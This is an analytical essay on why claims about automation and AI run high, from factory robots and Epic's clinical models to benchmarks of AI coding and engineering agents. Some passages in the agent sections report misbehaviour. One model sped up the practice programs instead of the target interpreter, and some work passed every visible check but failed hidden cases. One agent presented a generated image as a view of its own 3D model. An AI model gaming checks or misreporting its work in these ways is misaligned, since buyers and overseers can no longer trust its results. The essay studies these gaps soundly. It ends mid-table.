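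Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker over the four years. This fits a J-curve, but it doesn't show that the firms gained overall. Faster growth after a fall may only bring a firm back to where it would have been without AI, and the data don't show when the gains exceeded the losses.

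Leaving out firms that closed also makes the result look better than it is. Suppose 100 firms with equal output adopt AI, ten of them close and the other 90 increase their output by 5%. Counting only the survivors gives 5% growth, but the total output of the original 100 has fallen by 5.5%.

### Studies that found gains from robots

The evidence on industrial robots is more favourable. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour worked, or roughly 5% over the period. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots produced 20 to 25% more within four years and employed about 10% more people. Better firms were more likely to buy robots, and the researchers tried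 to allow for that.

These studies are strong evidence against the view that factory automation usually fails. They are probably more positive than the AI study partly because most of the robots were a mature product by then. Similarly, the problems in the RAND study of process plants came mainly from untried steps.

But automation can produce an average gain even if many buyers get less than the vendor promised. A robot that raises output by 20% is a good investment for many buyers, even if it was sold on a promise of 40%. Neither study compared the results with what the vendors had promised. The AI study didn't either, so it can't show whether the firms' early losses were larger than they had been told to expect.

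### Slow start or permanent failure

Start-up data from Merrow and colleagues at RAND can help distinguish a plant that is slow to start from one that performs badly. They found that output was about 40% of design capacity in the first three months and then rose quickly. Their text gives about 63% for months 7 to 9 and reports only a marginal gain in months 10 to 12. That conflicts with their average of 72% for months 7 to 12, so the 63% may belong to an earlier quarter. Either way, the average plant had made most of its first-year progress by month 9.

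The differences between plants also stayed as wide as before. If the weak plants had just been slow to start, they should have begun to catch up as the good ones levelled off. Merrow and colleagues concluded that a plant that works badly after 12 months has serious problems, which take a lot of new capital to fix.

A later RAND review seems to allow more time for improvement. In *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, Hess (1985) found that innovative process plants typically take four or five years to resolve their basic performance problems. Merrow and colleagues could not test this because many of their plants had no data beyond the first year.

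Both findings can be true. A plant may stay at 50% through its second year, then recover in its fourth because the owner replaced the equipment that kept failing. In that case, time alone did not close the gap, and any comparison with the original claim should include the cost of the new equipment. GM's Hamtramck plant also became efficient eventually, but only after its managers removed some of the technology GM had installed.

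The trend is therefore more informative than the level, if the owner also records what caused it. Suppose two plants are both at 60% of design capacity after nine months. One rose from 40% to 50% to 60% in successive quarters as its staff fixed faults, few of which came back. The other has been at about 60% since its third month, and the same two machines cause most of its stops. Waiting makes sense for the first plant, but the second needs a repair or a redesign, and its owner would learn little by waiting another quarter.

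A rising trend can also mislead if the plant is getting easier work, more staff or a lower target. When the Postal Service lowered the sorters' hourly goal, for example, the same machine looked much closer to success. To show that a system has improved, its owner has to keep the original measure and count any extra people and money.

Even good records can't settle the argument if nobody has said how long the improvement should take. After one bad year, a supporter can say the gains will come in the second, and after two, in the fifth, so no result can prove the claim wrong. It becomes testable only if the seller or sponsor names a date and a level of performance in advance. Tesla did this with the Model 3, so anyone could see that it reached its weekly target, but six months late.

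The date should be based on the size of the expected loss. In the example of the 100-worker firm, the firm loses 20 units of output to the redesign and then produces ten extra units each year, so it should break even at the end of the third year. If it is still behind in the fourth, the forecast was wrong. Keeping the new system may still be better than going back to the old one, since the firm can't recover the money it has already spent. But that decision depends on future costs and output, and it doesn't make the original claim correct.

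## How claims are produced and why the published ones run high

A buyer can check a claim that includes a number and a date, but the number is likely to be too high even if the seller measured it honestly.

Part of the reason is luck. Suppose five companies sell software that sorts invoices, and each product is right 70% of the time. Each company runs one small test, and the scores vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. One product might score 66% and another 73%. The best of the five scores will average about 76%:

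expected best score = 70 + 1.16 × 5 ≈ 76

The largest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A buyer who picks the company with the highest reported result should still expect 70%, about 6 points less than reported, even though all five companies reported exactly what they measured. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

| Number of scores to choose from | Average best score, 84 invoices per test (error 5 points) | Average best score, 930 invoices per test (error 1.5 points) |
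|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| 20 | 79.3% | 72.8% |

Larger tests reduce only the part of the problem that comes from having few cases. If a company tests its product at a site that happens to suit it, testing more invoices from that site will still overstate how well the product works elsewhere.

Real products also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true accuracies of the five products also had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would average 78%, and the product that earned it would have a true accuracy of about 74%. The buyer should still choose that product, but should count on only half of its measured lead over the average.

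A single developer can produce the same effect by trying five versions, five alarm thresholds or five hospitals and advertising the best result. Withholding low scores has a similar effect. If every company that scores below 70% does this, the published scores will average 74%, even though each one is true.

### Epic's figures and everyone else's

Epic is one of the few vendors whose claims have faced enough outside tests to show how large the effect is in practice. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for every published outside test of the company's prediction models and found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They compared the AUROCs from these studies with the figures in Epic's own documents, most of which were based on one to three sites.

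| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | 0.01 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.11–0.18 |

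Epic's figure is higher in all six comparisons, but the size of the gap varies greatly. Patel and colleagues single out the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models because Epic's confidence intervals lay above the independent ones. The case against the readmission model is weak, since the two intervals (0.73 to 0.74 and 0.68 to 0.73) both include 0.73. That model scored 0.72 to 0.76 at three hospitals near Duke University, about what Epic had reported. Its independent average is lower partly because it includes a study of 467 patients having antibiotic treatment outside hospital, for whom the model was no better than guessing.

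The end-of-life result also depends on who was in the studies. The model had an AUROC of 0.82 in a study of 215,731 people aged 65 or over. Two much smaller studies of cancer patients gave 0.73 and 0.71, which lowered the average to 0.76. As with the sepsis model, the AUROC is lower when a test includes fewer healthy people. Counting only the large study, the shortfall is 0.07, about half the figure in the table.

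A model normally loses some performance when it moves to a new hospital. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed published AI scores for intensive care and found that the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average in outside data. A model learns some quirks of its developer's patients and records, and these don't carry over. The review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* covers seven studies that tested a model on both inside and outside data. In five of them, no outside score was higher than the inside one. A loss of this kind could account for the first three rows of the Epic table but is probably too small to explain the other three.

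Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that outside researchers had since validated its current sepsis model at four health systems. That is fair, since the second sepsis model did roughly match Epic's figures, but hospitals had bought the first-generation models based on the figures for those models.

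The independent average may also be biased. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals may not publish disappointing results, which would make the average too high. Publication could also bias it downward, because journal editors may find a famous product's failure more interesting than its success.

A vendor's model can miss its claimed accuracy and still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a sepsis alarm for children in two emergency departments. The alarm was less accurate than the vendor claimed when scored by the threshold and timing that staff actually used, though the study's abstract gives neither accuracy figure. Yet after the alarm went live, children with sepsis got their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner and their first antibiotics about ten minutes sooner, although the antibiotic result was borderline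 and could be chance. The death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 children) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could also be chance. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes may also have helped.

### RAND and the $81 billion

Forecasts of savings are harder to check than accuracy figures, and readers more easily lose track of the conditions attached to them. In *Health Information Technology*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) estimated for RAND that electronic records and related systems could save American health care over $77 billion a year through efficiency alone. The figure that became famous, $81 billion, also included safety gains.

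An opinion article, Computerworld's *The unfulfilled promises of HIT* (2013), describes the RAND report as vendor-funded and credits it with driving growth in the records industry. Vendor funding doesn't make an estimate wrong, and readers could judge the assumptions for themselves. The main assumptions were that 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices would adopt the systems within 15 years, that the systems would exchange records with each other, and that staff would use them effectively. According to PSQH's *Health IT & Quality*, the savings estimate was also based on an assumed productivity gain of between 1.5%, as in retail, and 4%, half the telecoms industry's gain. Using figures from industries where computers had already raised productivity is a little like choosing a favourable test site, although halving the telecoms figure was a precaution.

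The 2005 researchers wrote that their estimates were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". Kellermann and Jones quote that sentence in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises* (2013), but their conclusion refers to "the predictions our RAND colleagues made". Since even RAND's own staff treated a conditional estimate as a prediction, a hospital board or a member of Congress could hardly be expected to distinguish the two.

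Kellermann and Jones had not worked on the original study, according to ECRI's *Organizations Must Reengineer Processes to Achieve Health IT's Promise* (2013). They found that quality and efficiency had improved only marginally, if at all. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange records, and hospitals' failure to change how they worked. In their view, the 2005 analysis was sound and the savings would come once its conditions were met.

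That defense of the forecast is too generous, because Hillestad and colleagues had themselves warned in 2005 that nothing in the market pushed vendors to make their systems compatible, and that hospitals would pay for the systems while insurers and patients gained. A hospital that prevents a drug injury even loses income, because the patient goes home sooner. They therefore called for government action. The government later offered doctors and hospitals billions of dollars to adopt and use the systems, but it didn't require anyone to save money. In 2013 most providers still earned more by treating more. Scientific American's *How to Revive the Promise of Better Health Care through IT* quotes the RAND researchers as saying that providers had "little incentive to use health IT in ways that reduce costs".

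The size of the shortfall is unknown, because neither RAND review gives a measured saving to compare with the $81 billion. National health spending rose from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion between 2005 and 2013, but it might have risen further without computers. The review was also published only eight years into a 15-year forecast in which early savings were low. By then, only 27% of hospitals and 40% of doctors had a basic system. Adoption has since become universal, according to Patel and colleagues, but the condition that systems be "used effectively" has no threshold, so nobody can say whether the forecast's conditions now hold.

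### Watson at MD Anderson

Someone inside the buying organisation often wants the purchase as much as the seller does. In 2012, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was to use IBM's Watson software to read the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients and advise doctors on treatment and suitable clinical trials. The hospital had put the project on hold by the end of 2016, after spending $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017).

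Auditors from the University of Texas System, which runs the hospital, found that the project had skipped the normal approval process for information technology. DataBahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* quotes this finding and adds that the hospital paid the contractors' invoices in full. According to a report reposted by MacSurfer, Lynda Chin, who led the project, also set up the agreements with IBM and with the consultants who were to write a business plan for the resulting products, most of them without competitive bidding. Competing bids and an ordinary technology review would have given people with no stake in the project a chance to ask for evidence.

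The audit alone can't support the case's use as a standard example of overpromised AI. The auditors did not assess whether the software worked, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, and IBM called the pilot "a success". The record establishes the cost and that the system was not in clinical use, but it includes neither the promised accuracy nor the accuracy achieved. The university was still looking for partners to apply similar technology to cancer and did not rule out IBM, a spokeswoman told Xconomy in *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*.

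### "A fleet of robots"

Vendors can exaggerate through wording as well as numbers. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, the chief executive of Figure AI, wrote on LinkedIn about its work for BMW: "We currently have a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations." But a BMW spokesman said that only one Figure robot was working at the South Carolina plant at any given time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours, as Del Rey reported in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* (2025). The robot moved to live production around March, still doing one task.

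Figure did not answer Del Rey's questions before the article appeared. Adcock then accused the article of "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and threatened to sue for defamation, as quoted in *Figure AI and the $39 Billion Question*, an unsigned piece on a small site called The Mimic. The Mimic had seen no sign of a lawsuit by February 2026. According to Temkin's *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* (2025), when an interviewer asked Adcock on stage whether the BMW work was a pilot or a commercial deal, he talked about the value of running robots every day and gave no details of the contract.

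Adcock's sentence may have been defensible if read literally. Several robots could have taken turns, though BMW would neither confirm nor deny this. Roboticists also use "end-to-end" for software that turns camera images directly into movement. But an investor would probably have pictured several robots at work on a production line, and Figure was reportedly trying to raise $1.5 billion at the time.

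The work did grow into a real deployment, which BMW, in Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, calls a successful pilot. The company has since brought in Figure's next model for a logistics task. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the targets for the first robot: three parts every 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no human interventions. It doesn't report how often the robot met them. The target pace is about 129 parts an hour. The published totals work out to 72 an hour, or 56% of that, though the running hours may include time when the robot was waiting for the welding equipment.

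Figure does sometimes publish unflattering numbers, such as the 44% failure rate in its test in 30 homes.

### What buyers reward

Approval rules favor optimistic forecasts even when sponsors are honest. Suppose a board approves only projects with a forecast return of at least 15%. A project that will earn 12% gets through only if its sponsor overestimates the return by at least 3 points. Sponsors of such projects may underestimate as often as they overestimate, but the board rejects the underestimates, so every 12% project it approves will earn less than forecast.

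Contracts also affect what sellers claim. In an invented example, a machine will make 800 units an hour and the seller earns $200,000 on each sale. Claiming 800 gives the seller a 40% chance of winning the order, and claiming 1,000 raises that chance to 60%.

| | Expected profit from claiming 800 | Expected profit from claiming 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays in full on installation | $80,000 | $120,000 |
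| Seller repays $500 for each missing unit an hour | $80,000 | $60,000 |

Under the first contract, the seller earns more by exaggerating. Under the second, it owes $100,000 if it wins with the higher claim, so it earns more by being accurate. Any penalty above about $333 per missing unit would have this effect. The penalty has to be large compared with what the claim is worth. The Postal Service accepted $500,000 for its slow pre-production sorter under an $874 million contract, which is less than 0.1% of the price.

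A contract may also forbid the buyer to publish test results without the seller's consent. If sellers consent only when the score is above average, the effect is the same as if they hid their own poor scores. Hospitals could evidently publish tests of Epic's models, since a meta-analysis of them exists. But only certain institutions can see the documents containing Epic's own figures, so outsiders can't easily check how the company arrived at them. BMW and Figure have never disclosed the price or length of their agreement. By the journalist's own account in Poulson (2024), *$2.6 billion AI-powered robotics company hired two law firms*, he took down an article that year after Figure's lawyers demanded that he remove material they called confidential.

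### Why famous failures are a poor sample

Selective reporting makes vendors' claims too optimistic, but it can also make a history of automation too pessimistic. Suppose companies install 1,000 systems and 100 of them fail badly. Journalists write about half of the failures and 2% of the successes, producing 50 stories about failures and 18 about successes. Someone who reads all 68 would conclude that about three quarters of such systems fail badly, although only one in ten did.

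Denver's baggage carts, GM's robots and the Watson project are well documented because they went wrong at great expense. Munich's baggage system worked, but people mostly mention it as a contrast to Denver. Adding vendors' success stories wouldn't make this set of cases representative, because vendors choose them for having gone well.

Some researchers chose their cases by a rule or drew on broad surveys, which is better evidence of what usually happens.

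| Study | How cases got in | What the results were compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | All published outside tests that a set search found | The vendor's own figures |
| Merrow and colleagues | 43 process plants that companies volunteered | Design capacity |
| MacDuffie and Krafcik | 62 car plants around the world | Other plants |
| McElheran and colleagues | US Census Bureau data on factories and firms | Other plants, and the same firms over time |
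| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries | Other industries |
| Koch, Manuylov and Smolka | Spanish manufacturers, 1990 to 2016 | Firms without robots |

The RAND plants are the least representative, since most were innovative. The census data and the robot studies come closest to showing how automation turns out for ordinary firms, but they don't include vendors' claims. Only the Epic review both searched systematically and compared results with the seller's claims, and it covers one company's hospital software. We therefore still don't know how often automation in general falls short of its claims, or by how much.

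## Where AI agents show the same gap, and where they differ

Sellers of AI agents usually state their claims as benchmark scores. Researchers have recently compared several of these scores with what happened to the work afterwards. Most of this evidence is about software, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record every change. It shows several of the same faults that held back factories and hospital systems.

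### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program as a pull request. A maintainer, someone responsible for the program, reviews it before merging it into the official version. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks from real open-source projects. An agent solves a task if its code passes a set of automated tests, and no maintainer reviews the code.

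METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. To measure that strictness, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%.

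After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24 points higher than their merge scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so nearly a third of that gap came from maintainers also rejecting good human work. Some rejected changes broke the project's style rules, which is easy to correct. Others did not fix the problem or broke something else.

METR warns against treating this as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the study is also from 2025.

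In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, introduced a benchmark meant to score whether a maintainer would accept a change. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They also wrote the marking criteria, some of which are blockers. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero, because the maintainers would refuse the change outright.

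One task was to write a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. A user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move, so the maintainer had made this grounds for rejecting the change.

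Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives results for version 2.0 of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. It is tempting to read 49.1% as the share of changes a maintainer would merge, but in the first version the score also deducted marks for lesser faults:

score = share of solutions that pass every blocker × average mark of those solutions

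If version 2.0 uses the same rule and the passing solutions earned 80% of the marks, about 61% of the solutions would be fit to merge (49.1 ÷ 0.80).

The choice of tasks matters even more. On the first version, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, so a buyer has to know which set a score refers to. The maintainers write the marking criteria but don't review each solution themselves. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests and these criteria decide the mark, and an AI model applies the criteria for questions of code quality. The score therefore only approximates a merge decision, though much more closely than tests alone.

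### Cases that the agent did not have

A robot that works in a demonstration can fail on a parcel its maker never tried. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, measured the same effect in engineering work by AI agents. Their benchmark has 26 tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster, and gives an agent between 4 and 18 hours for each. The agent gets some example cases to work with. The researchers then score its finished work on hidden cases as well, using the same formula where they can:

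deployment gap = score on the provided cases − score on the hidden cases

Across 14 models and the 21 tasks that allowed this comparison, the gap averaged 18 points. Each model also forecast its results from the log of its own run, and these forecasts implied a gap of only 5.5 points. The models gave ranges meant to contain the true hidden score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it in only 55% of runs.

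For example, in a task that required rebuilding solid parts from drawings, the best attempt by Google's Gemini 4 Argon reproduced two example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange and zero for a bracket, because it missed details that the examples did not contain. In another task, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up a small version of the Python programming language, but it sped up the practice programs instead. One in seven software attempts passed every check available to the agent and then scored zero on the hidden cases.

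The gap was 10.6 points where the hidden cases resembled the provided ones and 23.8 points where the researchers had deliberately made them different. Two tasks that required work on new machines or new regions had gaps of around 70 points. Without those two tasks, the overall average gap falls from 18 points to 12.

When Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told them to verify every change, the agents more often resubmitted their work unchanged, and their scores did not improve. Their checks used the cases they already had, much as GM's simulations included only the failures the modellers had thought of.

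The provided cases were still a good guide to which work was better. Ranking the 14 models by their scores on those cases gave almost the same order as ranking them by their hidden scores (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order). Choosing among eight attempts by their scores on the provided cases achieved about half the gain of a perfect choice.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The researchers kept 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed automated checks, and they rejected any task on which a leading agent got two thirds of the way from the starting solution to the target. This filter lowers every agent's scores. It has probably also widened the gap, because the researchers would often have rejected tasks where an agent's good work carried over to the hidden cases. Cole and colleagues say their results do not describe typical engineering work.

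### A faster part in a slower model

In a linked production line, a better machine at one station may add nothing to the output. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result with an AI agent, which rewrote one layer of an image-recognition model to make it run faster. The new layer was much faster than the old one when tested alone, but the whole model ran more slowly with it in place.

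The reason was how the chip stores data. It keeps recently used data in a small, fast cache and fetches everything else from slower main memory. In the separate test, each layer had to fetch its input from main memory, which the new code did better. Inside the model, the previous layer had just produced the input, so it was already in the cache. The old code could make use of the cached input, and being better at fetching from main memory no longer helped the new code.

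Zeng and colleagues describe two other ways a part can pass a test alone but fail when installed. Code that reads slightly beyond its own data may do no harm in a small test but crash the full model, where it isn't allowed to read the neighbouring memory. Code that helps a model read a user's prompt faster may not help it write the answer faster, because writing uses different calculations.

Their remedy was to test the agent's changes inside the complete model and keep only those that made it faster there. All ten language models tested then ran faster, by an average factor of 3.9 on one type of chip and 7.0 on a newer one. These gains are relative to a standard, unoptimised way of running the models, so a company that already uses expert-written code would gain less. The slower image model is a single case, so it shows that a test of one part can be misleading, but not that this happens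 often.

### More code for people to review

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, so there was no shortfall on the measure it had chosen.

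Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with practice, without the initial fall of a productivity J-curve. After accounting for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% to AI use, so other causes may explain some of the doubling. The gain was larger in projects begun since 2022 and almost absent in old ones. The site was also favourable, with unlimited use of commercial AI tools, and the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for other firms.

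The extra work fell to the reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the people who still reviewed changes increasingly approved them without comment. The count of merged pull requests could not reflect these changes in how code was reviewed.

It is unclear how much harm followed. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and repairs after merging did not increase. These are good signs, but these measures mostly cover faults that somebody notices within the period studied. Reviewers also learn how a program works by reading their colleagues' changes, so a team that reads less of its code may have problems years later as a result.

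Other evidence suggests that the extra reviewing is common. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, though about a quarter of them described the increase as less than moderate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 collections of open-source AI code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. For changes with a trace of AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That difference disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

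In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work beyond review. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers who had not adopted the same tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The total gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. MIT Sloan and Quartz (2026) report results for other stages.

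| What the researchers counted | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% (MIT Sloan) or 20% (Quartz) |

The gain is smaller when the measure is closer to what a customer receives. A firm that judged its tools by lines of code would think its output had risen more than eightfold.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can stand in for the other, and a value close to zero means that each is of little use without more of the other. The standard formula, with equal weights assumed here for simplicity, is:

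output = (½ × AI work^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI work rises to 2.8 times its old level and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. A firm in this position would gain almost nothing from a faster agent but a good deal from quicker review, testing and approval.

The last stage is demand. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. Kroger's robots also had more capacity than customer demand required. However, people have limited time for apps, so a better app may win users from a worse one without raising total use. An app that finishes a job sooner may even lower it.

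### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

The most quoted evidence that people overestimate AI tools comes from a trial of models that are now long out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, for which METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Where AI was allowed, developers could still choose to work without it.

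Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Doctors using AI scribes also overestimated how much time they saved, though the software usually did save them a little.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | |
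| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, developers from the first one | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows programmers in general. The developers they studied knew their projects extremely well and worked to high standards, which left AI little room to help. In an earlier experiment that Lobentanzer reviews, developers hired online wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI, but estimated the gain at only about 35%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Among 4,867 developers, those with an AI assistant completed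 26% more tasks, give or take about 20 points.

The last two rows of the table come from a trial that METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. By then, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

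Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 27%, but if the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. This kind of trial therefore gets less accurate as the tool gets better. METR itself no longer expects the 19% slowdown to hold for current agents.

### Models that improve within months

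The mail sorters were meant to last ten years, and a buyer who found them too slow could do little except repair them or wait. A company with a disappointing AI agent can often switch to a better one within months.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. People judge whether a paying client would find the result at least as good as what a professional delivered. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold improvement in 13 months that no factory robot has matched.

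Better models account for only part of this. By the summer, the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with the company Scale AI, had also improved the test conditions by giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Buyers can arrange most of this themselves, so the gain is still real.

Such a rise can change a buyer's decision. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project. An agent's attempt costs $150, the limit set for Fable 5, and checking the result takes $60 of someone's time. If the work is no good, the buyer still has to pay the professional.

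| Share of projects done well enough | Saved on professionals, per project | Cost of attempt and check | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $15 | $210 | −$195 |
| 15.8% | $95 | $210 | −$115 |
| 41.3% | $248 | $210 | +$38 |

With these invented prices, the agent pays for itself once it succeeds on more than 35% of projects. A company that tried one in the summer of 2026 and gave up would have made the right decision at the time, but that decision would have been wrong by November. The calculation also depends on the check being reliable. One agent passed off a picture from an image generator as a view of its own 3D model, and nobody could tell without opening the model.

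A single model's results also vary by type of work. GPT-6 Astra averaged 44.2% overall on Cole and colleagues' tasks, but 57.3% in physical engineering and 35.7% in scientific computing. A team that mainly does scientific computing and planned around the average would get worse results than it expected. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not set every task's target the same way.

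A buyer can't tell from the length of a job whether an agent will do it well. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professional longer. They needed only minutes for some digital art that takes a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music that a skilled person can write down quickly.

### Cheap trials and identical copies

Testing an agent costs far less than testing a factory. Claude Fable 5.2 made eight attempts at each of the 26 OWE-Bench tasks, at an average of $105 per attempt, for a total of about $22,000 in model fees, plus computer rental. The Postal Service signed an $874 million contract for its sorters before the first machine had run a factory test. A company that drops an agent after a month loses some fees and staff time. It may lose much more if it has already rebuilt its work around the agent or let experienced people go.

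Every customer also gets the same model. The sorter at Dulles had the supplier's technicians beside it and ran faster than the others, but all copies of an AI model are equally capable. A test of one copy therefore applies to all of them under the same conditions, and any fault in the model reaches every customer at once.

An agent's score can depend heavily on test conditions such as the time limit. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, its score rose by 14 points, even though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The model had paced its work to fit the limit it was given. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when the limits were an eighth of the full time or less, but lost to it by 10 at full length. A buyer who needs an answer in half an hour could therefore choose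 the wrong model by relying on accurate full-length results.

Copies of the same model don't always produce the same work either, since a model can succeed at a task on one try and fail on the next. Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% on OWE-Bench, but would have scored 68.3% if only the best of its eight attempts at each task had counted.

### When an update undoes a validation

The drawback of fast replacement is that a buyer's test results can soon apply to a product no longer in use. A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients can rely on the result until the model or the patients change, but an AI developer may replace its model several times a year.

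A new model is usually better on average, but it may have different faults. When METR compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model had many more changes pass the tests. It also had more changes that passed but that the maintainers found did not work properly. A company that had learned how much the old model's test results overstated its performance could not have assumed that the new model's results were overstated by the same amount.

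The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem with an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge until its average for four older models matched the 3.3% given by human evaluators, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Success rate according to people | According to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
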